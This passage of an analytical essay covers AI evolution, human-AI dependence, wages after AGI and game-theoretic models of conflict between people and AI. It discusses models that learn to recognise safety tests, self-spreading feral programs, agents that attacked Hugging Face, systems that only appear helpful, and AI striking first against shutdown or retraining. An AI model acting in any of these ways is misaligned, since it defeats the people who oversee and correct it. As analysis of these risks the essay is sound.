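They point out that companies are not the only ones selecting. A company may select for obedience, while websites that use its model select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and criminals select for whatever gets past a filter. Boudry replies that all of these people are breeders with purposes of their own. He also thinks a variety of breeders makes AI less likely to converge on one dangerous type, just as different breeders have produced many kinds of dog. But this variety is reassuring only while each breeder can control what it produces. If even one produces a program that spreads by itself, the good behaviour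 of the others doesn't contain it.

Developers select against deception when they detect it, by retraining or replacing models. In terms of the Price equation, retraining can more than offset selection for deception. Boudry notes that newer models have scored better on tests of whether they behave as intended. But a model that had learned to recognise the tests would also score better, so developers need other evidence to tell whether a model's behaviour has improved.

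### Can people breed what they don't understand?

Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding under full human control could go wrong. As systems grow more complex, developers will have to judge them by outward behaviour, because nobody will understand their inner workings well enough. Tests of behaviour easily miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of finding nothing. If the model performs ten million tasks a day, it will cause about ten disasters a day.

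Boudry replies that breeders worked this way for thousands of years and produced excellent dogs without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich admit that it sometimes went badly, as when potato breeders accidentally produced poisonous varieties.

The main weakness of the comparison with dog breeding is scale. A dangerous puppy can bite only the people near it, and its owner has time to notice before it has puppies. But a company can put a new model on millions of computers in a day, and every copy will have the same fault. Breeding opaque systems would be much safer if developers released them as slowly as dogs reproduce, but few companies would wait that long if their rivals did not.

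### Controlling reproduction

Müller's group wants AI reproduction to remain under central human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, says this control "needs to be absolute and complete". The group asks for so much because control that stops 99.9% of copies can still favour the ones it misses. But complete control would be extremely difficult to achieve over models that people can download and modify at home, and it would give whoever held it enormous power over everyone else's AI.

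Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose assessing five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether it can vary them, for example by rewriting or retraining itself
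- whether rewards, markets or the need to avoid detection favour some variants over others
- whether it can reach websites, cloud computers, robots or institutions

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had some of these properties. They could reach external computers, and the notes they passed to one another were a simple kind of inheritance. But OpenAI had started the copies, so the agents weren't a self-reproducing lineage. An assessment of this kind would have identified replication as one of the main properties still missing.

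Rana and Singh would also require developers of powerful agents to keep records of the agents' ancestry. They would prohibit agents from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require every version to carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke. These rules are much easier to audit than a general promise to stay in control. But revoking a signature stops a program only on computers that check for one, so a feral program would do best on computers that don't check.

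## Can AI's dependence on humans keep the two together?

AI that escaped human control would be less dangerous if it couldn't survive without people. Samuel Butler based his hope for kind machines on this kind of dependence, and writers returned to the idea once programs could copy themselves. In *Artificial Life* (1991), Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, expected organisms designed by humans to emerge within fifty to a hundred years.

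Farmer and Belin's early example was the computer virus, which copied itself from one floppy disk to the next. Random changes almost always broke it, so new kinds appeared mainly when a programmer wrote them. Farmer and Belin described this as evolution through symbiosis, in which people alter the "genomes" of their tools (the programs and blueprints) and both benefit, much as when carmakers revise a design. The tools might later gain control of their own genomes and could then modify themselves.

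They expected economic pressure to make machines less dependent on humans. One of their examples was a NASA study of mining machines on the Moon that would dig up aluminium and make copies of themselves, starting from 100 tonnes of equipment. Such a mine is attractive because nobody has to go there to build the second one. If independence makes a machine worth buying, people will keep paying to reduce the dependence that protects them.

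Dependence may not protect people even while it lasts. Suppose some AI systems make people richer, and richer people buy more computers. Every AI system can then spread onto the new computers, including systems that did nothing to help. A system that uses some of its resources to help people will spread more slowly than rivals that use everything to copy themselves.

### Help as insurance

Lo and Zhao found a way around this problem. Copies of one AI model share code and often data centres, so a single fault can disable all of them. People then decide which copies to repair. If they favour copies that were useful to them, helping people works like insurance for a copy. It is a slight disadvantage in normal times but makes repair more likely after a disaster.

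In their model, an instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model. A lineage is a set of instances with the same inherited policy, such as a model family. One AI generation is a cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year. The main quantities are:

- p, the probability that a shared failure hits the lineage in a given cycle
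- c, the fraction of its resources that an instance gives up by helping people instead of copying itself
- s, the accuracy with which people target repairs: they restore a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s
- h_H and h_A, the number of successors an instance gets after a failure if people restore it, and the number it gets from the lineage's own repairs

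Selection favours the policy with the fastest growth over the long run. Growth compounds, so one terrible cycle can outweigh many good ones. Suppose that failures strike in 2% of cycles, helping reduces growth by 5%, people target repairs with 90% accuracy, and the lineage can't repair itself. The table compares three policies over 49 normal cycles and one failure.

| Instances that help | Instances people restore after the failure | Growth given up in each normal cycle | Final size, relative to a lineage that never helps |
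|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 28% | 32% | 1.4% | 1.6 |
| All | 90% | 5% | 0.7 |

The lineage in the middle row grows most because it buys some insurance without paying for too much of it.

The mixture works only if instances of one lineage behave differently from one another. If they all act alike in each cycle, only the top and bottom rows are possible, and never helping wins. Copies of one model may well behave alike, since they run the same code. Lo and Zhao confirm that such coordination makes helpful behaviour harder to sustain.

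### How much help does selection favour?

If people offer repairs but no rewards in normal times, the share of helpful instances that selection favours is:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the share is 0 or 1.

The first term, which Lo and Zhao call the hedge, is the value of help as insurance. It grows when failures are more common or help takes fewer resources. The second term, leakage, is the effect of repairs to instances that never helped. The last term, substitution, is the effect of the lineage's ability to repair itself.

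With the illustrative numbers, the hedge is 0.02/0.05, or 40%. Leakage lowers it by about 12 percentage points, to 28%. Self-repair lowers it further, to zero once the lineage's own repair capacity exceeds about 23% of what people provide. Even without self-repair, selection favours no help at all unless people target repairs with more than about 78% accuracy.

More reliable AI would weaken the incentive. If failures occurred in 1% of cycles instead of 2%, the favoured share would drop from 28% to about 8%. Deliberate shutdowns would strengthen the incentive, because a coordinated shutdown counts as a failure in the model. If people switched off every instance in 5% of cycles, chosen at random, and restarted mainly the helpful ones, the favoured share would be about 88%. This would be extremely disruptive, and people would have to keep the power to do it.

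Routine rewards look more promising. Suppose people also give an instance extra resources in normal times, with the same 90% accuracy. A reward worth 6.25% of what an instance normally earns would make up for what it loses by helping. Selection would then favour a lineage in which every instance helps, even if the lineage can repair itself, as long as it can still use what people give it. Customers who pay for useful assistants already do something similar, although they may also reward flattery.

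Selection in the model is also slow. A lineage with the favoured 28% share that started at 1% of the population would need about 470 cycles to catch up with one that never helps. Even with three-month cycles, that would take more than a century, and companies will have redesigned their models many times by then. Developers' choices about what to build will therefore probably matter much more than this kind of insurance, at least while developers remain in charge.

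### Is some help enough?

Selection could favour some helpful behaviour and still leave people worse off. Lo and Zhao give the growth rate of the human population as:

γ + Λ × [fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋]

Here γ is the growth rate without AI. Λ measures AI's influence, which rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. β₊ is the benefit from helpful activity, and β₋ is the harm from activity that serves only the AI's own spread.

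If AI's influence can grow without limit, γ eventually stops mattering, and helpful activity must make up more than β₋/(β₊ + β₋) of the total. This threshold is half when help and harm are equally strong, so the 28% in the example is too little. Even perfect targeting would raise it only to 40%. To reach half with 90% accuracy, the cost of helping would have to fall from 5% to about 3.2%.

The requirement could also be much lower. An AI system that spends its earnings on more copies of itself may do little harm. If its harm were a tenth as strong as the benefit of help, about 9% would be enough. An upper limit on AI's influence would also lower the requirement. Suppose help and harm were equally strong, and normal human growth could make up for half of the harm from entirely unhelpful AI at its maximum influence. The requirement would then be 25%, and 28% would satisfy it.

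Nobody has measured these quantities. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of plausible-looking values, with no self-repair and no rewards, and found enough help in only 2.4% of them. Making all four of their main assumptions more favourable raised the figure to 99.7%. They stress that these percentages are not probabilities of coexistence.

The formula also measures AI by its effect on the number of people. In many countries people have become richer while having fewer children, so an AI that made everyone's life better might not increase the population. And a population could keep growing while its members lost most of their freedom, as has happened with cattle.

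### Why complete dependence would protect people

Too small a share of help doesn't necessarily lead to human extinction. In the example, the AI can't repair itself. If it harmed people so much that their numbers fell, fewer people would be left to repair it. Later failures would then shrink the AI population and weaken its influence, and the human population could recover.

Lo and Zhao prove that an AI population of this kind can't drive human numbers to zero, as long as its influence has an upper limit. This guarantee is weak because the two populations might still rise and crash repeatedly, which would be terrible for the people who lived through a crash.

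The protection also requires the dependence to be almost total. Suppose failures occur in one cycle out of twenty, and a lineage grows by half in each of the others. Nineteen normal cycles multiply it by about 2,200, so it will keep growing in the long run even if only one instance in 2,000 survives each failure without human help. A few forgotten backups on working computers might provide enough survivors.

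Once AI can outgrow the human population without any help, people depend on AI being helpful enough. In the model, a larger human population can repair more AI, which makes helping people more valuable and so lets the human population grow. The same loop can run in reverse. Lo and Zhao simulated one such case 1,000 times with identical starting conditions, and AI became helpful enough within ten human generations in 52% of the runs. The runs differed only by chance. In one that went well for people, five early failures held back the AI population while the human population grew, whereas one that went badly had only one early failure.

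### How the dependence can weaken

A lineage can also use its resources to build its own repair capacity. In the example, a lineage that gives up 1% of its normal growth to help people receives extra repairs equal to 16% of human capacity. If putting the same 1% into its own backups would provide more repair than this, selection favours the backups and stops favouring help entirely. A small improvement in repair technology could therefore change behaviour suddenly, without a gradual decline in help beforehand to warn people.

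AI can also outgrow the people who repair it, even if the technology doesn't change. Suppose the lineage's own repair capacity is 5% of what people provide to each instance. Selection then favours a helpful share of about 22%. If the number of instances grows fivefold while total human repair stays the same, each instance gets a fifth as much repair from people. Self-repair is then 25% of the human contribution, above the 23% limit, and the favoured share falls to zero.

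How far this dilution applies depends on what broke. A technician replacing a burnt-out machine in one data centre can't work in another at the same time, but a programmer who fixes a fault in shared code fixes it for every copy. Lo and Zhao assume the first kind of repair when they model dilution and the second when they study how the two populations affect each other.

People may also stop checking which AI systems deserve repair, because checking takes time and money, while everyone may benefit from the helpful AI it encourages. In the model, if people who never check benefit as much as those who do, those who check leave fewer descendants and eventually disappear. If those who check get some extra benefit, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it.

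In the example, if careful people have 90% accuracy and everyone else chooses at random, at least 69% of people must be careful for the average to reach 78%. Below that level, selection favours AI that doesn't help, so careful people gain nothing from being careful.

Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited trait, which is hard to believe. People don't inherit a habit of auditing software. They copy it from one another, so it can spread or vanish within a few years. They can also pay someone else to check. Hardly anyone tests their own food for bacteria, because tax-funded public inspectors do it. A good inspectorate could solve the free-riding problem, but it would also be the obvious target for anyone who wanted an unhelpful system restored.

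### What happens when control ends

Humans can also encourage AI systems to help them by restricting those that don't, much as withdrawing enough systems that cut corners would stop such systems from spreading. But if checks are imperfect, severe penalties can instead favour systems that only look helpful or that spread where nobody is checking.

Even successful control may not have lasting effects. Lo and Zhao show that once people lift the restrictions, the AI population moves towards whatever behaviour the remaining incentives favour. Suppose helpful instances outnumber unhelpful ones by 1,000 to 1 when control ends, and people then repair both kinds equally often. If helping puts an instance at a 5% disadvantage in each cycle, and a human generation lasts 50 cycles, the ratio falls to about 77 to 1 after one generation and 6 to 1 after two. Unhelpful instances become the majority during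 the third.

In one set of simulations, Lo and Zhao applied penalties and rewards for 40 cycles and then removed both. Over the next 50 cycles, the share of helpful systems averaged at least 87% in all three cases, but the long-run shares were 48%, 38% and 20%. Good behaviour soon after control ends is therefore weak evidence that it will last. People would be safer if they set up lasting rewards for helpful systems while they still had control, because starting later would leave fewer helpful systems to reward.

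### What dependence is worth in a bargain

AI's dependence on people gives them something to bargain with, but it may not get them good terms. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans and AI as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. In this model, an AI that doesn't care about people will give them resources only in return for what they add to its output. If its output would fall by 30% without them, it loses by giving them more than 30% of the resources.

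Whether this is enough depends on how large a share of resources people need. In the formula Mohseni uses for human welfare, if AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need a quarter of them to be as well off as they were before AI. A deal can then benefit both sides if the AI's dependence on people is 30%, but not if it is 20%. If resources became ten times as productive, people would need only a tenth of them, and even a 20% dependence could be enough. But if the AI no longer needed people at all, no such deal would be possible.

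An AI that depends completely on people might still pay them badly. A mining company depends on its miners, but if it is the only employer for miles around, it may pay them just enough to keep them working. Mohseni finds that an AI with enough bargaining power would do the same, which could leave people worse off than they were before AI.

Competition between people makes this worse. If several groups can supply the same thing, each has to undercut the others, and the price falls until none of them gains from the deal. Only people who control something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the one factory that makes a certain part for chips, have real leverage. They might do very well while everyone else becomes poorer.

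People could also have leverage over an AI because they can do damage, for example by cutting off power. But the same damage matters less to an AI that produces more. Damage that reduces its output by a tenth today would reduce it by only a hundredth if its output grew tenfold.

An AI that doesn't need people could also leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that people would then keep what they had before, as long as the AI took nothing they use. But the AI could break this condition without attacking anyone. If it could outbid people for land and electricity, they would lose both through legal sales.

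The growing independence of AI is an assumption in this argument. Mohseni notes that AI's dependence on humans may never end if new tasks for humans keep appearing. Treating all AI as a single bargaining party is also convenient but questionable, since rival AI systems might compete for human partners. Mohseni replies that such competition could raise the human share only up to the value that people add, which still falls to zero if AI stops needing them.

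### A more hopeful model

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) is more optimistic about mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides. People would rely on AI for memory, prediction and physical work, while AI would rely on people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. Chakraborty argues that this can last if institutions keep the benefits mutual and important decisions reversible.

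The model tracks people and AI systems on several measures, including resources, trust and social acceptance. In a version with a single measure x, the equation is:

dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³

Here b is outside support, and ν keeps growth bounded. A is the strength of the forces that restrain change, including governance, minus the strength of the benefits that reinforce each other. If A is positive, x settles at the same level wherever it starts. If A is negative, x may have several resting points, and its starting point can determine which one it reaches. Governance raises A, so it makes a single stable outcome more likely.

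But a stable outcome may be a bad one. Chakraborty calls any point where change stops a "coexistence equilibrium", and the main stability proof doesn't require people to be well off there. In simulations with moderate governance, a score for how well both sides do reached 0.991. Without governance, AI dominated and the score was only 0.320. With too much governance, AI didn't dominate, but the score was still only 0.352 because the rules had suppressed useful AI as well.

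Chakraborty also ran the simulation from 1,225 starting points, which differed in how developed AI was and how strong governance was. About 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI, and 7% to a state with little benefit for anyone. These are shares of a grid of invented starting points, so, like Lo and Zhao's 2.4%, they are not forecasts. The more informative result is that coexistence was common when AI started out weak and domination was common when it started out strong.

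The two models disagree mostly because Chakraborty's fixes how much each side needs the other throughout a run, while Lo and Zhao's lets that need change as AI improves and multiplies. Most of Lo and Zhao's pessimistic results come from this change. Their model is therefore the better guide to a future in which companies are trying hard to make AI work without people. Chakraborty's is more useful for the present, when governments can still choose how strict to be.

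### What AI needs from people now

AI systems need people less for mental work than they did a few years ago. The papers on dependence are an example. The economists Lo and Zhao report that ChatGPT and Claude checked and extended their formal model, derived several results and prepared drafts. They say the idea and framework were theirs alone, and that they reviewed and edited everything. Mohseni also used Claude for mathematical analysis and drafting. These are the researchers' own accounts, and they don't show how many errors would have remained if nobody had checked the work.

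Companies can also put more AI agents to work on a problem than any human team could match. According to Lo and Zhao, OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how liquids and gases flow. The company's figure measures how much work a laboratory can hand to AI, but it doesn't show whether the agents could have carried on without the company's staff, computers and money.

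Figures for how much work AI does can easily exaggerate its independence. Suppose AI could do 95 of the 100 jobs needed to keep a data centre running, but only people could replace a failed transformer. The data centre would eventually shut down without them, so AI would still be completely dependent on people in any bargain. The figures can also make this dependence look more lasting than it is, because a single robot that could do the last five jobs would end it almost immediately.

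AI still needs people most for physical work. People mine the metals, build and run the chip factories, repair the power lines and deliver the spare parts. No chip industry or national power grid runs without human workers. Mohseni expects this dependence to end only if AI can do all the work that people do, or if robots can take over the whole supply chain for computing. He recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires humans, as well as how capable AI is.

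People's dependence on AI matters just as much, because they can withhold repairs or switch systems off only if they can manage without AI. Lo and Zhao apply their insurance formula here too. If each human generation has a 10% chance of a failure that only people who can manage without AI would survive, and keeping that ability reduces growth by 30%, selection favours keeping it only a third of the time. This fraction shrinks as AI becomes more reliable. A power company that trains engineers to restart the grid by hand will have higher costs than a rival that leaves everything to AI, and may lose its customers long before anyone needs those engineers.

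## Would people keep a place if AI did every job better?

If AI could repair itself, people could no longer bargain by withholding repairs. They might still find work, because an employer can gain by hiring people even when AI is better at everything. This is the usual reason for expecting people to keep their jobs alongside very capable AI. It is harder to say whether the pay would be enough to live on.

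### Why the better worker still hires

Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 100 machine parts or make 10 repairs, while a person can design one part or make five repairs. The AI is faster at both tasks, but it is 100 times as fast at design and only twice as fast at repairs.

If the AI does its own 20 repairs, it spends two hours in which it could have designed 200 parts. A person needs four hours for the same repairs, but could have designed only four parts in that time. If the AI hires the person to do the repairs, any payment worth more than four designs and less than 200 leaves both better off. If they settle on 50, the AI gains 150 designs and the person gains 46.

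Economists call this comparative advantage. The person has it in repairs because she gives up a fifth of a design for each repair, while the AI gives up ten designs. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She hires an accountant who takes twice as long, because he charges $300 and she can earn $500 in the half hour she saves.

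### When the AI can copy itself

The lawyer has only so many hours, but a company that needs more AI work can run more copies. Suppose a copy costs $1 an hour to run and does an hour's worth of a person's repairs in 30 minutes. The AI then does that work for $0.50, so no one will pay a person more than $0.50 an hour for it. Someone who works ten hours a day would earn at most $5, even if she needs $10 a day to live.

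This is consistent with comparative advantage, because she can still find work at just under 50 cents an hour and both sides gain from it. Matthew Barnett made this point in 2025 in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace people in every kind of work.) Comparative advantage implies that people do better trading than not trading, but it sets no lower limit on their wages.

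Cheap AI would lower the price of many things people buy. If robots cut a worker's living costs to $2 a day, she could cover them with four hours' work at 50 cents an hour. Low wages do the most harm when a necessity such as food stays expensive.

### What has to stay scarce

Copies of the AI are cheap to run only if there are enough computers. Suppose chip factories can't keep up with demand, and other customers will pay $1,000 for an hour of the AI's design work. If the AI can do an hour's worth of human repairs in half an hour, those repairs cost $500, and a person could charge almost as much for them. Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result in *We Won't be Missed*, where wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. Wages stay high only if computing power remains scarce relative to its valuable uses.

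People's place also depends on whether they consume the resource that AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein point out that humans don't need AI chips to survive, so an AI short of chips could save its chips for its most valuable work and pay people to look after the servers. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to maintain its own servers, and might let people "starve in the dark".

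Suppose the land that grows a person's food for one day could instead power AI that does 30 hours of human work. If land were the only cost of running AI, competition would push the price of those 30 hours down to the rent on that land. A person who worked ten hours would then earn a third of what she needed for food, whatever the dollar wage. But if chips made up at least two thirds of the cost of AI work, ten hours' pay would be enough. Being priced out of food in this way is the economic counterpart of competitive exclusion, and it again depends on how much the two sides' needs overlap.

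Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI could relieve an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, which would leave chips as the bottleneck. But the AI could presumably build chip factories too, which would end the shortage that had been keeping up people's wages.

Work that customers value partly because a person does it might also remain scarce. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, calls this the "relational sector". Many patients, for example, might prefer a human nurse even if a robot were more skilled. Such preferences could support many jobs, but the customers would need an income. If people earned money only by looking after one another, they would still have to buy food and electricity from whoever owned the farms and power stations.

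### How far could wages fall?

The economist Anton Korinek models humans and AI agents as the same kind of thing. Both supply work and use up scarce resources, so they can compete for land or energy as well as trade with each other. If AI agents can earn and spend money, they can also buy from each other, and an economy could keep growing with hardly any human buyers. In related models, wages stay high while enough tasks still need people, but they can fall sharply before AI has taken over every task, so years of good wages would be weak evidence that they would last.

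Barnett's argument starts with a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

- Y is total output, and A is the level of technology.
- L is labour, including AGI that can replace workers.
- K is capital, such as factories and roads.
- W is land, or anything else that investment can't increase.
- a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. They show how strongly output responds to each input.

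In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is aALᵃ⁻¹KᵇWᶜ, where A is technology, L is labour, K is capital and W is land. With a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, wages fall by about 60% if AGI multiplies the supply of labour by ten and nothing else changes. If capital also grows tenfold, wages still fall by about 21% because the supply of land is fixed. If labour and capital both grew a thousandfold, wages would halve unless technology became twice as productive.

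Technology might well improve by more than that, and Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI arrives. But he expects progress to slow eventually. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would make the economy about 10¹²⁹ times more productive, which is hard to imagine. Once progress slows, adding more AGI would push wages down.

Before the Industrial Revolution, starvation set a lower limit on wages. When wages fell too low, workers died, labour became scarcer, and wages recovered. AGI would remove this limit, because the supply of labour could keep growing while people starved. Barnett guesses that there is about a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. His guesses account for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer people.

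Restrepo is more optimistic about work. He expects AI to take over every task that would otherwise hold back growth, but he thinks people may keep some tasks that growth doesn't depend on. In his model, output eventually rises in proportion to computing power and labour, so extra computers don't reduce what a worker adds. Average wages can then be higher than before AGI, even though they become a tiny share of total income. He and Barnett disagree mainly over whether something like land will eventually limit production. If it does, wages could fall in Restrepo's model too.

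Experience so far supports optimism, since wages have risen through two centuries of automation. In the United States, workers' share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). But earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people could move into more complicated ones. Someone replaced by a calculator could learn to decide which sums were worth doing. If an AI could make those decisions too, she would have much less work to move into.

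### What happened to horses

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by almost 90%, from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Earlier, the number of horses had grown as railways spread, because people still needed them to haul goods to and from the station. Then cars, trucks and tractors took over most of the remaining work.

A horse in 1940 could still pull a plough, and it presumably still had a comparative advantage in something, but its owner had to feed it whether it worked or not. In 1915, around a quarter of harvested US cropland had grown feed for horses and mules. Once a tractor could do the same work for less than the cost of feed, a farmer gained by getting rid of the horse and using the land for something else. Many owners stopped breeding horses, and some sold them for slaughter.

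In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky uses horses to show that the usual explanation of comparative advantage assumes both parties continue to exist and need only decide what to make. Two countries that trade sausages for buns may both be richer for it, but the example leaves out the possibility that one would be even richer with the other's land.

American horse numbers later recovered to several million, largely because people enjoy riding, which tractors can't replace. But horses still depend on people wanting them.

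### How people differ from horses

Unlike horses, people own land, houses and companies, and they can live on income from that property even if nobody wants their work. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off in this way, even if wages collapse. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. Still, a retired teacher with a good pension can already live comfortably without a wage.

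Many people own almost nothing, however, and would need a share of the wealth that AI produced. Unlike horses, they can also vote for governments that tax AI companies and give everyone an income. This protection depends on people using their votes before the owners of AI become powerful enough to ignore them.

People are also the customers. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, which gives companies a strong reason to produce what people want. But that reason lasts only as long as people have money to spend. If AI agents or a few rich owners had most of it, companies would have more reason to build data centres than bakeries.

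Property doesn't protect its owner unless someone enforces the owner's rights. Yudkowsky points to the Native Americans, who could trade with Europeans and still lost most of their land. Europeans sometimes gained more by taking the land than by trading with the people who lived there. A person with a house and shares is much better placed than a horse, as long as the courts still recognise her ownership.

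### Living under a shared law

In *Prefer law to values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) thinks people should worry more about whether robots live under the same law as them than about whether robots share their values. He compares the future to moving abroad. Someone choosing a new country would want useful neighbours and protection from theft and violence. She wouldn't look for a country full of weak and stupid people, or study its opinion surveys closely.

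While robots were roughly as capable as people, the two could be productive partners. Once robots were far more capable, people would be more like retirees in a foreign country, with little work to offer but able to live off their property. Hanson thinks this arrangement could last if the robots used the same law to settle disputes among themselves. A robot that wanted to take a person's house would then have to weaken rules that also protected its own property.

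Property law might not protect humans, because laws can distinguish between groups. European settlers in North America enforced property law among themselves while taking land from the people already living there. Robots could similarly respect each other's property but not humans'. Humans would be safer if the law made it hard to exclude them, for example because humans and robots jointly owned companies and investments.

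Another problem, which a commenter on Hanson's essay raised, is that a shared law would need some way to stop power from becoming too concentrated, because an AI that controlled everything would have no equals it needed to keep the peace with. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest if there are many AI systems and none can overpower the rest.

### Why people and AI might attack each other

Salib and Goldstein start from a more dangerous situation, in which AI systems are about as capable as people and have somewhat different goals. Under present law, an AI system is property, so a company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals can switch it off or retrain it, and the police and courts would take the company's side. The AI and people therefore each have a reason to strike first.

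In their model, each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. For people, this includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Each cell shows the payoff to people first, then the payoff to AI.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| People leave AI alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

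In a prisoner's dilemma between people and an AI, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by leaving it alone. If the AI leaves them alone, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. The same reasoning applies to the AI, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each of them 3,000.

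A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because if either side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish the winner. A legal right not to be switched off would be similarly weak, because people could withdraw it whenever it suited them, and the AI would know this.

### How contracts could change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts instead. For example, an AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If either side failed to deliver, the other could sue. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce.

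These contracts would be worth nothing unless the AI also had the right to own property and the right to sue for harm. Otherwise, its owner could take whatever it earned, and people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. Companies already have all three rights, although they aren't people and pursue goals of their own.

In the model, each completed deal gives each side 3 units, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001. If both expect to keep trading for long enough, each does better by trading than by attacking.

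The result depends on how much each side values the future. Salib and Goldstein say that impatience would generally just mean more deals were needed, but this is true only if the impatience is slight. If each side values every deal 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth 3,000 (3/0.001), and attacking yields more. Trade yields more only if the discount per deal is below 0.06%. An AI might make thousands of deals a day, so this isn't necessarily a serious obstacle, but it becomes one if either side expects that the other will soon stop needing the deals.

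Contracts also don't remove the danger that each side attacks because it expects the other to. Suppose long-term trade is worth 6,000 to each side, and people think the AI will keep the peace with probability q. Trading is then worth 6,000q on average and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q), so trading is better only if q is above one half. If trade were worth 10,000, q would only need to be above one sixth. Salib and Goldstein think that giving AI rights would help here too, by showing that people intended to cooperate.

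Some studies have linked trade to peace between groups. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who were able to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they may not apply to AI, because neither group in these studies could do all of the other's work far more cheaply.

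### When contracts stop working

A peace settlement can be unfair even when war would hurt both sides. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war between people and an AI would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer a peaceful split that gives them more. But if the AI had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 72% and people only 8%. Both sides would still gain by avoiding war, but people might have to accept little more than 8%.

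An AI that could easily defeat people and had no use for their work would have no reason to honour its contracts with them. Salib and Goldstein write of this case, "We are dead either way." They think only an extremely powerful AI would be in this position, because even an AI that was better at every job could have more valuable uses for its time or chips than the jobs it left to people.

Their proposal could also help an AI reach that point. It might trade peacefully for years, use the profits to become more powerful, and attack once it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein would therefore not give AI a right to improve itself, to copy itself freely or to keep its activities private. They would also withdraw its contract and property rights if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. This seems sensible, but it means people would still have to monitor AI closely and be able to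 punish it.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that powerful AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade With Ants*, replies that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing away other insects, or carrying glue to a crack inside a wall. She estimates that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day.

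Grace thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or promise them anything in return. If we could, we might offer them honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the kitchen, and both sides would be better off than if we poisoned them. AI can already communicate with people, so the usual comparison of people to ants is misleading.

The best reply is that communication makes a deal possible but doesn't ensure that it's a good one. Ants can do things that people can't, whereas Grace concedes that AI may eventually be able to do everything that people do. People could still offer to stay out of its way. But ants that agreed to leave a kitchen would keep their lives and lose the kitchen, and people might get only a similar deal. Even that would be much better than extinction, and a creature has to be able to communicate to bargain for it.

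### Would AI spare a little sunlight?

Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, disagrees with people who hope that AI will leave the Earth alone because there is so much else in the solar system. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar panels, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would reduce its energy by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. That is the same fraction as $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it.

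People could try to buy the sunlight, but they would have to offer something the AI couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky doubts that people could use that sunlight to produce more of what the AI wanted than the AI could produce itself.

One answer is that an AI might be content with much less than all the sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that companies want AI that works hard on difficult problems. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. Eventually somebody would build one that kept looking for more energy.

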